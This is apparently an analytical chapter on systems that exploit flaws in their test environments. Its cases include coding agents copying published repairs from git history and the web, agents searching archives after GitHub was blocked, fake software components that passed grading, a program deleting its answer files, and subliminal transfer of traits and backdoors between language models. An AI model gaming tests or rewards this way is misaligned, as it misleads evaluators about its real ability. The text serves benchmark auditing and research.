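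*The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors and no capacitors, on a board whose electronic switches could connect the transistors in many ways. Oscillation was extremely unlikely to arise by chance, so the score also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Ten of 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some circuits, however, scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, with tracks on the printed circuit board acting as the aerial. These signals were steady enough over the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score.

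The experimenters gave no credit for frequencies up to 60 Hz, so that hum from the 50 Hz mains supply would not count as oscillation, but this rule did not exclude radio signals. Because the score rewarded noise, the radio is partly a case of specification gaming. Specification gaming does not explain two other cases. Some earlier circuits stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope that measured them, because it had been giving them a path to zero volts. Some genuine oscillators also stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

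### Faults in simulators and test set-ups

A simulated circuit could not have picked up those radio signals, because a simulator contains only the influences its programmers wrote into it. Bird and Layzell conclude that evolution in simulation cannot produce new kinds of sensor as nature does. Simulated evolution can still exploit errors in the simulator, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of this and other surprises.

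When Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim, some sped through the water by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. The simulator moved time forward in steps and treated speeds and forces as constant within each step, a shortcut known as Euler's method. The errors are small for slow movements but accumulate for fast ones. A weight on a frictionless spring shows why. Its true energy never changes, but at every step Euler's method multiplies it by

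1 + (ωh)²

where ω measures how fast the spring oscillates and h is the length of a step. If ωh is 0.01, the energy grows by 0.01% per step, which nobody would notice in a short simulation. For a spring ten times faster it grows by 1% per step and doubles in 70 steps. The twitching creatures gained their energy from errors of this sort.

In a second case, from automatic program repair, researchers scored candidate programs by how closely their output matched the correct output, which they kept in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly broken. One program had deleted the files, and without them the scoring function gave every program full marks. The researchers meant the score to depend only on each program's output, but the programs could also alter the files that held the answers. Coding agents have since found answers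 in their test environments.

Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. He wanted to keep them from evolving to copy faster so that he could study another trait. His system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and removed any mutant that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, which distinguished it from the main environment. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so the system did not remove them.

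Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those of the normal one. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that speed up copying. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then copy faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line and removing any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

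These accounts show that optimisation can use unmodelled channels, but not how often it does. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes and chose 32 from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. Few people submit an experiment that went as planned, so the 32 surprises could have come from a hundred experiments or a hundred thousand. The collection also favours channels that somebody noticed, often because the result looked absurd. If a simulated creature had owed only 2% of its swimming speed to integration error, the error would probably have gone unnoticed. Lehman and colleagues describe surprising results as common, which may be true, but their method cannot show it. Bird and Layzell do report that 10 of 20 runs succeeded, but not how many of the other runs produced radios.

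### Predictions that change their own data

A learned model can also affect the data on which people later judge it. A bank that predicts a high risk of default will charge the customer more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use the word "performative" for predictions that influence their own outcomes. Standard learning theory assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution, D, which amounts to a domain assumption that the model's predictions do not affect the world. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ. The quantity to minimise, the performative risk, is then

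PR(θ) = the expected loss of model θ on cases drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ therefore changes both the predictions and the cases.

Their simplest example is a biased coin. Each coin carries a mark, X, which is either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, but the true probability is

1/2 + μX + εθX

where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the feedback. Suppose that μ and ε are both 0.2 and the coin is marked +1. With θ at zero, heads comes up 70% of the time. A model trained on those results predicts 70%, but using it raises the true rate to 74%. Retraining gives a prediction of 74%, which raises the true rate to 74.8%, and further rounds approach 75%, where the prediction and the outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, and here it has θ = μ/(1 − ε).

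The stable model is accurate, but another model has a lower loss. Under squared error, performative risk is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), which is one third in this example. That model predicts that heads will come up 83.3% of the time, but heads actually comes up 76.7% of the time. Its average loss is still lower than the stable model's, at 0.1833 against 0.1875, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable, and this outweighs the error. A search that scored models by their results in use would therefore favour the less accurate prediction.

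Repeated retraining does not always converge. If the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half, and 0 otherwise, each retrained model reverses the previous one. The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues guarantees that retraining converges to a stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data can move for a given change in the parameters, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Once ε reaches that ratio, retraining can fail to converge. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that suitably regularised retraining converges however strong the feedback is, if the data contain a stable signal, which is roughly a part of the target that the model does not influence. The model then converges to the direction of that signal. These results are about idealised losses. Perdomo and colleagues also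 ran an experiment with real credit records, but they simulated the applicants' reactions, so it does not measure how strong the feedback is at any bank.

### Training methods that reveal an incentive

The coin example shows that a model can gain by changing its data, but ordinary training may never find that gain, because it fits each model to existing data. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learner does find it. The paper calls an incentive hidden if acting on it would improve the score but the learner would not learn to do so, even with unlimited capacity and training. Its experiments show that changing the training method can lead a learner to act on a hidden incentive, even when the scoring rule stays the same.

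In the first of two small tests, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes all the randomness from the other in the next round. This adds at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error but lowers the next round's by the other number's full variance. Ordinary training, which responds only to the current error, produced the intended answer.

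The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point to the current reward but takes a full point from the next one. An agent that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −1/2. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so they wanted it to defect, and it did when they used a standard algorithm.

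Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method that trains several learners together and periodically replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. Learners now often failed both tests, especially in large populations. This outer selection compares results over a longer period than each learner's own training, so it favours learners that have made their own future easier. The longer period cannot explain why failures also occurred when selection followed every step. Krueger and colleagues attribute these failures to a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round and is receiving the reward for it. In support of this, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, failed without any outer selection. In three of the five runs shown, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

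The team also simulated a news recommender. In the simulation, showing users an article always increases their interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see return less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and the mix of users change faster. Typically only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a training method can increase drift but doesn't measure how large the drift is on any real platform.

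One attempt to remove the incentive rotated learners among copies of the environment, so that any benefit from a learner's behaviour went to the next one. In the two small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level of ordinary training, although up to 20% of moves were still cooperative in one setting. It did not work well in the recommender. Passing a test in a simple environment therefore does not show that the same incentive is absent in a slightly richer one. The score was also identical with and without population-based training, so specifying only a performance measure does not determine which behaviour training will produce.

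### Traits carried by unrelated data

Language models change their own data more directly, because developers train new models on text that older models wrote. A later review, also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023), covers a proof that such retraining converges if the training set contains little enough generated data. Convergence does not rule out other effects of that data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that have no apparent connection with it. They called this subliminal learning. In the news report *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, Hughes writes that the study was published in *Nature* in 2026 and that violent tendencies were passed on through data that never mentioned violence.

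The basic experiment uses two copies of a language model. A system prompt tells the first copy, the teacher, that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. They train the second copy, the student, on the rest, without the prompt about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may then answer "cat" much more often than before training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original study found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes in the openly available Qwen2.5-7B.

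The filter checks what the numbers mean, but the teacher's preference is transmitted through its choice of numbers. Earlier work that Nief and colleagues cite found that the effect disappears if training skips the tokens (the units of text a model processes) where teacher and student would have made different predictions. One hypothesis is that certain tokens are entangled, so that making one number more likely also makes "cat" more likely. The mechanism differs from that of the evolved radio because the training score did not reward a love of cats. The student acquired it as a side effect of the changes that helped it match the numbers.

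If the entanglement depends on a model's particular weights, the effect should be strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, and researchers usually find that it is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests of transfer between two different models, OLMo and Qwen, with three animals. A Qwen student with an OLMo teacher that favoured cats named cats in 1.2% of its answers, compared with 2.0% before training. With a Qwen teacher and an OLMo student, the largest rise was for dogs, from 11.9% to 13.2%, while the figure for tigers fell from 11.3% to 6.2%. However, a common starting model may not be strictly necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work that achieved transfer between different models when the teacher's questions covered a broad range of subjects.

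Nief and colleagues replicated the effect for more animals than the original study, but also found strict limits. They trained most of their students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common and economical method that leaves a model's original weights W₀ unchanged and learns a correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are two narrow matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can have. The transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The best rank varied between animals, and there was no effect for dolphins at any rank. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of a LoRA correction, the effect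 disappeared.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt names the model and its maker. The rank-32 student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under this prompt did so in only 12.9% without a system prompt. Another student, trained at rank 8 under a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. Switching off the LoRA correction at the word "Qwen" in the prompt also removed most of the effect for cats and eagles.

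Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact and an unstable way to transmit behaviour. This makes it less useful to an attacker, but developers use LoRA and often train and deploy a model with the same system prompt. Those settings are part of the deployment environment and would not appear in a specification of the training data. A test without the usual prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears in normal use. The conclusion may not extend to the OpenAI models in the original study, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

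More recent studies found that the channel can transmit more than a favourite animal, though not always accurately. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on unrelated data from a better teacher. Number sequences could even transmit a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only under an arbitrary condition, although students never matched their teachers. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which covers 30 favourite colours among other traits, students sometimes acquired the teacher's trait less strongly than a similar one, so a check for the teacher's exact trait could miss the change.

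*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) showed that a student model can acquire a trait from a judge model without seeing anything the judge wrote. The judge only scored the student's answers, and the student's training used those scores as rewards. The trait passed to the student for some pairs of traits but not others, and the transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference in rewards between judges.

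## Tests whose environment gave away the answer

When researchers suspect that a test environment contains clues to the answers, they can run the same model on the same tasks with and without the clues. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the clues raised the score. Several teams have made this comparison for coding agents, and radiologists and computer scientists made a similar one for X-rays in 2018.

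### How a finished repair becomes a test

Many tests of coding agents reuse bugs that programmers have already fixed. SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws on public Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user describes a bug in a post called an issue, and a programmer later submits a repair, usually with new tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The benchmark's developers turn this into a task by restoring the project to its state just before the repair. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the agent receives only that old code and the text of the issue. Its repair counts as correct if it passes the programmer's tests, which the agent does not see, and breaks nothing that worked before.

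This procedure relies on the domain assumption that the agent cannot reach the original repair, but the repair is public. Most projects track their changes with a program called Git, which keeps the history in a folder beside the code. If someone copies a project today and switches to an old version, that folder may still contain all the later changes, including the repair. The repair also remains on GitHub and in later releases of the software.

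A program installed in the test environment can be a clue to the answer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool. The environment dated from after the fix, so its copy of jq no longer had the bug. The agent failed to reproduce the bug, inferred that someone had already fixed it, and went looking for the fix.

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 successful repairs by an agent based on GPT-4 and found that in 82 of them, the issue or its comments had spelled out the solution. This clue arrived through a legitimate input, like the letter in the corner of the hospital's X-rays. After they discarded these repairs and others that had passed only weak tests, the agent's success rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97%. This method can exaggerate the effect of a leak because it assumes that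 the agent would have failed without the hint. Later studies reran the tasks instead of discarding repairs.

### Scores with the leak open and closed

In 2025, a report on SWE-bench's public bug tracker showed that agents were finding later repairs in the stored history of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had checked. The benchmark's maintainers replied that this was an ordinary bug. Their code for removing later changes had missed some, and they issued corrected environments. They also said that the bug had affected a tiny fraction of runs, mainly by recent models. Critics pointed out that the team had made only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check old runs. The maintainers' explanation of the cause is convincing, but a bug that mainly affected the newest models was likely to matter more as models improved.

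Training can also reinforce the habit. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, confirms the fault and warns that a model trained by reinforcement learning in the uncorrected environments tends to earn its rewards by looking at later changes. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a case at Poolside, which develops coding models. Over one weekend, a model in training raised its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, by 20% by copying repairs from the stored history. The score reached about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard, but the model had not improved in the same way on other tests.

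Poolside removed the later history, but agents looked for the project on GitHub instead. When the team tried blocking GitHub, the agents searched web archives, other code-hosting sites and package registries, which distribute finished software. Some of these searches failed, but the training score rewarded a correct repair wherever it came from. The scoring function in the earlier program-repair experiment likewise rewarded the program that deleted its answer files.

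Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, published a larger audit in June 2026. Jain reports that an AI auditor read the records of 731 runs on SWE-Bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The benchmark has 731 public tasks, so this was probably one run per task. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the run passed. It judged that the agent had found the published repair on the web and copied it almost word for word in 57% of the runs, and had taken the repair from the stored history in 9%. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the answer.

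Cursor then repeated the tests in a stricter harness. A harness is the software that gives an agent its task and tools and scores its work. The stricter harness removed the project's history until scoring and blocked the internet, except for access to approved package registries. The table shows the percentage of tasks that some of the systems solved in each harness. SWE-bench Multilingual is a related benchmark that covers several programming languages.

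| System | Benchmark | Standard harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1 | 73.0 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7 | 54.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3 | 76.1 |

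Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than one point on either benchmark. This suggests that the strict harness does not make the tasks much harder for an agent that solves them unaided, and that most of the newer models' losses come from losing access to the answers. The leak also changed the ranking on SWE-bench Multilingual, where Composer 2.5 was almost three points ahead of Opus 4.6 in the standard harness but more than four points behind in the strict one.

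The share of copied answers is much larger than the drop in score, because a model may copy an answer that it could have worked out. Suppose that a model solves a share r of all tasks with a copied repair, and could have solved a share h of those without it. If nothing else changes, closing the leak lowers its score by

r × (1 − h)

For Opus 4.8, r is about 0.55 (63% of its 87.1% success rate). Its score fell by 14.1 points, so h is about 0.74, which means it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks by itself.

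Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, used a different harness and found similar figures when they revised the benchmark. One leading model had copied repairs from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of those when the team blocked GitHub. So r is 0.48 and h is 0.68, which gives a loss of about 16 points.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, because it promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses private code, and benefits if people distrust public tests. But its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest loss on SWE-Bench Pro, which Cursor had no reason to exaggerate. The auditor is a weaker part of the study because Jain gives no error rate for it, though the two sets of scores do not depend on its judgements. Cursor's test environments also predated the maintainers' correction to the stored history, and agents tried to retrieve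 answers more often when the prompt told them to work without stopping. The 57% and 9% are therefore specific to one model and set-up.

Pujun Zheng and colleagues (2026) revised the benchmark as SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which blocks code-hosting sites, hides test files and refines 102 tasks. According to Dan and colleagues, closing the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. Some results would change by chance because agents vary from run to run, but chance alone would produce roughly equal numbers of changes in each direction.

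Jain concludes that newer models retrieve answers far more often than older ones, though the increase was smaller for GPT models. Dan and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, may complicate this trend. With an open network and a cleaned history, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the project under repair in 25. This measure is narrower than Cursor's, which covered the whole web, but the difference in rates is large. Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the revised tasks with the network closed, so it rarely needed to look up an answer.

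Closing the network exposed another leak. The original harness graded each repair in the agent's workspace, so changes outside the repair could affect the grade. When agents could not download a software component, some made a fake one. In the runs that Dan and colleagues describe, repairs that relied on these fakes passed in the agent's workspace but failed in a clean copy. The team now grades every repair in a clean copy, as does *BeyondSWE* (2026), another coding benchmark.

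Similar leaks have affected other kinds of test. *DoGBench* (2026) tests agents on updating software documentation. In an earlier version, agents retrieved the original change in 31% of runs, even though the developers had disguised the project's identity. In a further 6%, they copied other agents' work that was still on the shared machine. *GameLogicBench* (2026) compared five agent configurations with the network open and closed. Four retrieved the original source code, and all four scored higher with the network open.

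Test developers have been slow to stop agents from finding answers on the internet or in a project's history. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) examined tests of repairing security flaws and found none that blocked internet access at the network level. In other security tests, the operators thought they had closed the network but had left it open. Some newer benchmarks, including *SWE-sweep* (2026), block access to both the internet and the project's history.

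### Answers stored in the model

A closed environment cannot remove what a model learned in training. Developers collect training text from the web, including public repairs, and a model may remember them. Unlike answers leaked by a test environment, memorised answers are stored in the model's weights and remain available in any environment. Dan and colleagues accept that their closed harness stops retrieval but not memorisation, so even the 99.4% may include some remembered repairs.

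Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, tested whether two Claude models, versions 3.5 and 3.7, relied on memory. They gave the models the text of an issue but no code or file names, and asked which files the repair had changed. The models named every changed file in 65% and 63% of cases for SWE-bench Verified, but in only 12% for BeetleBox, a similar collection from other popular Python projects. For the more recent tasks of SWE-rebench, the rates ranged from 8% to 19%.

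The models might know the projects in SWE-bench Verified better than those in the other benchmarks. Prathifkumar and colleagues argue that such knowledge should have helped with BeetleBox too, since its projects are also well known. That makes memorised tasks the more likely explanation, but they used only five BeetleBox projects, and naming a file does not show that a model can reproduce a repair.

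OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives more direct evidence. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. It used one model to question three others about the tasks and found that each could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the central change of one repair after seeing a short piece of the issue. It also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information supplied. In one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the issue did not mention, and in its reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later version.

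OpenAI's other reason, which also did not concern the stored history, was that many tests rejected correct work. Engineers examined 138 of the 500 tasks and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That rate does not apply to the full set, because OpenAI had selected tasks that an earlier model often failed. Some tests required a particular function name that the issue never gave, and others checked for fixes to bugs that the issue did not describe.

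OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Leading models' scores on the public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The audits by Cursor and by Dan and colleagues suggest that copied fixes account for some of that rise, though nobody has published how much.

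### Hospital marks in X-rays

In medical imaging, the image itself can contain the clue. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University's network. It measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

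A neural network trained to detect pneumonia in images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. It scored 0.815 on images from Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's, and a separate network identified each image's hospital more than 99.9% of the time. Much of the first network's success on the combined images therefore came from telling the hospitals apart.

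A simple calculation shows how valuable this clue was. Imagine a program that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases, and the NIH about 80% of the images without pneumonia. If ties count as half, the program's AUC is the average of these shares:

(0.91 + 0.80) / 2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 on their test images for a program that scored patients only by which hospital they came from. The program would be useless inside either hospital because every patient there would get the same score.

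The researchers also varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how many of the cases came from each. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network performed consistently on the Indiana images. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, it did better on new images from the two training hospitals, but not on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia. The researchers also could not identify everything that revealed which hospital an image came from.

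Developers of several COVID-19 detectors took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative X-rays from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. For *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. The networks relied partly on laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which. In one experiment, swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million, far more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

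They also found that testing at other hospitals can miss some of the clues a model relies on. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If either is associated with the disease in both places, a model can use it and still pass the external test, which reveals only clues that change between sites. Local checks are still necessary for current products, as the recalibration of Google's breast-screening system showed.

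### When looking things up is a legitimate skill

These results mean that a test score depends partly on the test environment. A buyer who saw only the 87.1% for Opus 4.8 would overestimate how well it repairs new bugs, which have no published fix. The 73.0% from the strict harness is a better estimate, though it still comes from particular projects and may include memorised answers.

A test environment can also lower a score. Dan and colleagues describe 44 runs by two models that failed because the agent had correctly updated a file that the grading program then tried to change. In 13 other runs, the agent's software supplied a different version of a program from the one the grader used, and the grader crashed. The effect of changing the agent software depended on the model. In a closed environment, switching between three agent software packages changed two models' scores by less than two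 points and a third model's by 7.5.

The case for an open network is that programmers look things up all the time. Adams and colleagues call web search a vital ability for an agent and argue that blocking it makes a test less like real work. In their example, an agent studied a related program on its author's website before solving a graphics task. It borrowed ideas without copying the answer, as a good programmer might. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), which describes a test that blocks web retrieval, acknowledges that agents may then miss legitimate details because some issues link to other pages or images.

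A test can fairly include retrieval when the same information will be available in use. If a company runs an old version of a public program and its developers have already published a repair, finding and applying that repair is probably the best thing an agent can do. A new fault in private code has no published repair to find. *BeyondSWE* applies this principle to a project's history by removing changes made after the task's starting point and keeping earlier ones, which a programmer could have consulted. Jain accepts that some tests should allow broad access, provided that their developers decide what they want to measure and report the set-up.

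The instructions matter too. An agent told only to fix a bug has no reason to think copying the published fix is forbidden. When Poolside added a sentence to its prompts prohibiting copying solutions from the web or the project's history, the model that had been copying most did so less often but did not stop. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. A buyer whose agents will have internet access could then compare the two scores to see how much of the result depends on answers that already exist.

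## Laboratory tests of commercial products

Outside researchers can also test a finished product, with its sensors, network connections and safeguards in place. These tests measure the system that customers use, but the researchers seldom know which model is inside or how the manufacturer trained it, so they have to infer causes from the product's behaviour.

### Microphones that respond to light

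Voice assistants treat any signal from their microphones as sound, even when light produced it. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 products, including Google Home and Amazon Echo speakers, a thermostat, an iPad and several phones. All 17 accepted voice commands delivered silently, as light. For most products, the team counted a test as successful only if the product recognised four different commands three times in a row. Two speakers responded at 110 metres, the length of the longest corridor the team could use, while two phones responded only within 5 metres.

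The microphones in these products contain a thin membrane that moves with sound and a chip that turns the movement into a voltage. Light on the chip creates a current, which the chip outputs as if it came from the membrane. When Sugawara and colleagues covered the chip with opaque resin, this effect disappeared. Light on the membrane still produced a signal, probably by making it vibrate. They call this a "semantic gap" between the physics of microphones and their specifications.

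The speech recognition correctly transcribed the signal it received, but the domain assumption that this signal came from sound was false. Manufacturers also assumed that anyone close enough to be heard was allowed to give commands, because walls and locked doors keep strangers out. The smart speakers did not check who was speaking by default, and they obeyed a command that reached only one of their several microphones. The researchers could unlock front doors and open garage doors through connected equipment.

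The team informed Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and other companies before publishing the results in November 2019. Amazon and Google told Fox News that they were reviewing the research, while Apple declined to comment, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers used a laser to hack Alexa and other voice assistants* (2019). A year later, Dark Reading's *Alexa, Disarm the Victim's Home Security System* reported that Amazon had changed its software to stop attackers from guessing a device's PIN by trying every number. Newer devices also had a cover over the microphone, though the researchers did not know whether their work was the reason. In their conference talk *Light Commands*, Rampazzi and Cyr (2020) said that some connected devices still carried out commands without any security check, and that a signal at one microphone was still enough to issue a command.

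The researchers' website, Light Commands, mentions no sign of malicious use. It also says that covers help only up to a point, because an attacker can use stronger light. *MetaGuardian* (2025) describes an add-on cover that blocked all the light at every angle tested, from a laser as powerful as the strongest used against the 17 products. A physical fix therefore seems possible, at least against lasers up to that power. The product tests date from 2019 and 2020, so they do not show how current speakers respond.

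### Encrypted conversations that reveal their topic

Chatbots usually send an answer over an encrypted connection a few words at a time, so that the user can start reading at once. The encryption hides the words but not the length of each message:

size of encrypted message = size of text + a constant

Anyone who can observe the encrypted traffic, such as an internet provider or the operator of a café's wireless network, sees the size and arrival time of each message. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both of Microsoft, tested whether this information reveals what the user asked about. For each of 28 models from major providers, they recorded the encrypted answers to 100 wordings of a question about the legality of money laundering, each asked 100 times, and to as many as 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart.

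The measure of success was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A stricter classifier usually has higher precision and lower recall, and the AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. Guessing would score about 50% on these data and a perfect classifier 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71.2%, for one of Amazon's models.

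In these data, nearly half of the conversations were about money laundering. In real traffic, any one sensitive topic is rare, and this changes the result a great deal. Suppose that there are N other conversations for each one about the topic, and that the classifier wrongly flags a share f of them. At recall r, then,

precision = r / (r + N × f)

McDonald and Bar Or assume 10,000 other conversations for every target conversation. At that ratio, a classifier that finds half of the target conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise 200 false alarms for every correct one. For GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, the classifier's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was 90.1%, but its projected precision was 1.1%, even at a recall of 5%.

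For 17 models, however, the projected precision was 100% at recalls of 5% to 20%, and for eight of those it was still 100% at a recall of 50%. At that precision, an eavesdropper could pick out some of the target conversations without any false alarms. But these projections rest on little data. For three OpenAI models, precision falls from 100% at a recall of 20% to 10.5% at a recall of 50%. By the formula above, a single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations would produce that 10.5%, and 2,340 is about a fifth of the 11,716. A projected precision of 100% therefore seems to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in a couple of thousand conversations. The true false-alarm rate could still be one in 800, which would put precision below 2% at a recall of 20%.

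Microsoft acknowledges in *Whisper Leak* (2025), its announcement of the findings, that the precision figures are projections limited by the amount and variety of the data. A patient eavesdropper might do better than the test suggests, because accuracy rose with more training data and the eavesdropper could combine evidence from several of the same user's conversations.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures, which they illustrate with GPT-4o mini, a model that was unusually hard to protect. Adding random text to each message lowered the AUPRC from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%. Mixing in dummy messages lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% but required two to three times as much traffic. Even small reductions matter because the base rate is low. In the main test, one model with an AUPRC of 93.4% had a projected precision of only 2.3%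 at a recall of 10%. This is consistent with Microsoft's conclusion that the random text now added on Azure leaves no practical risk, though a better classifier could make the attack practical.

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some providers declined to act, and several never replied. All the measurements predate these protections, so they do not describe the services that now have them. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the method outside research.

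The companies had some warning, because in 2024 another team had reconstructed chatbot answers from message sizes. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, responded that March by adding random text to its AI products' messages. OpenAI adopted a similar protection about 17 months later. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* collects further examples. One attack exploits a technique that speeds up a model by guessing several tokens ahead. By monitoring traffic patterns, researchers could identify more than 75% of the time which of 50 prompts a user had sent, both in research prototypes and in vLLM, a program companies use to run models. Protecting message sizes does not necessarily close the other channels, because each depends on a different part of the serving system.

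### Documents that a model treats as commands

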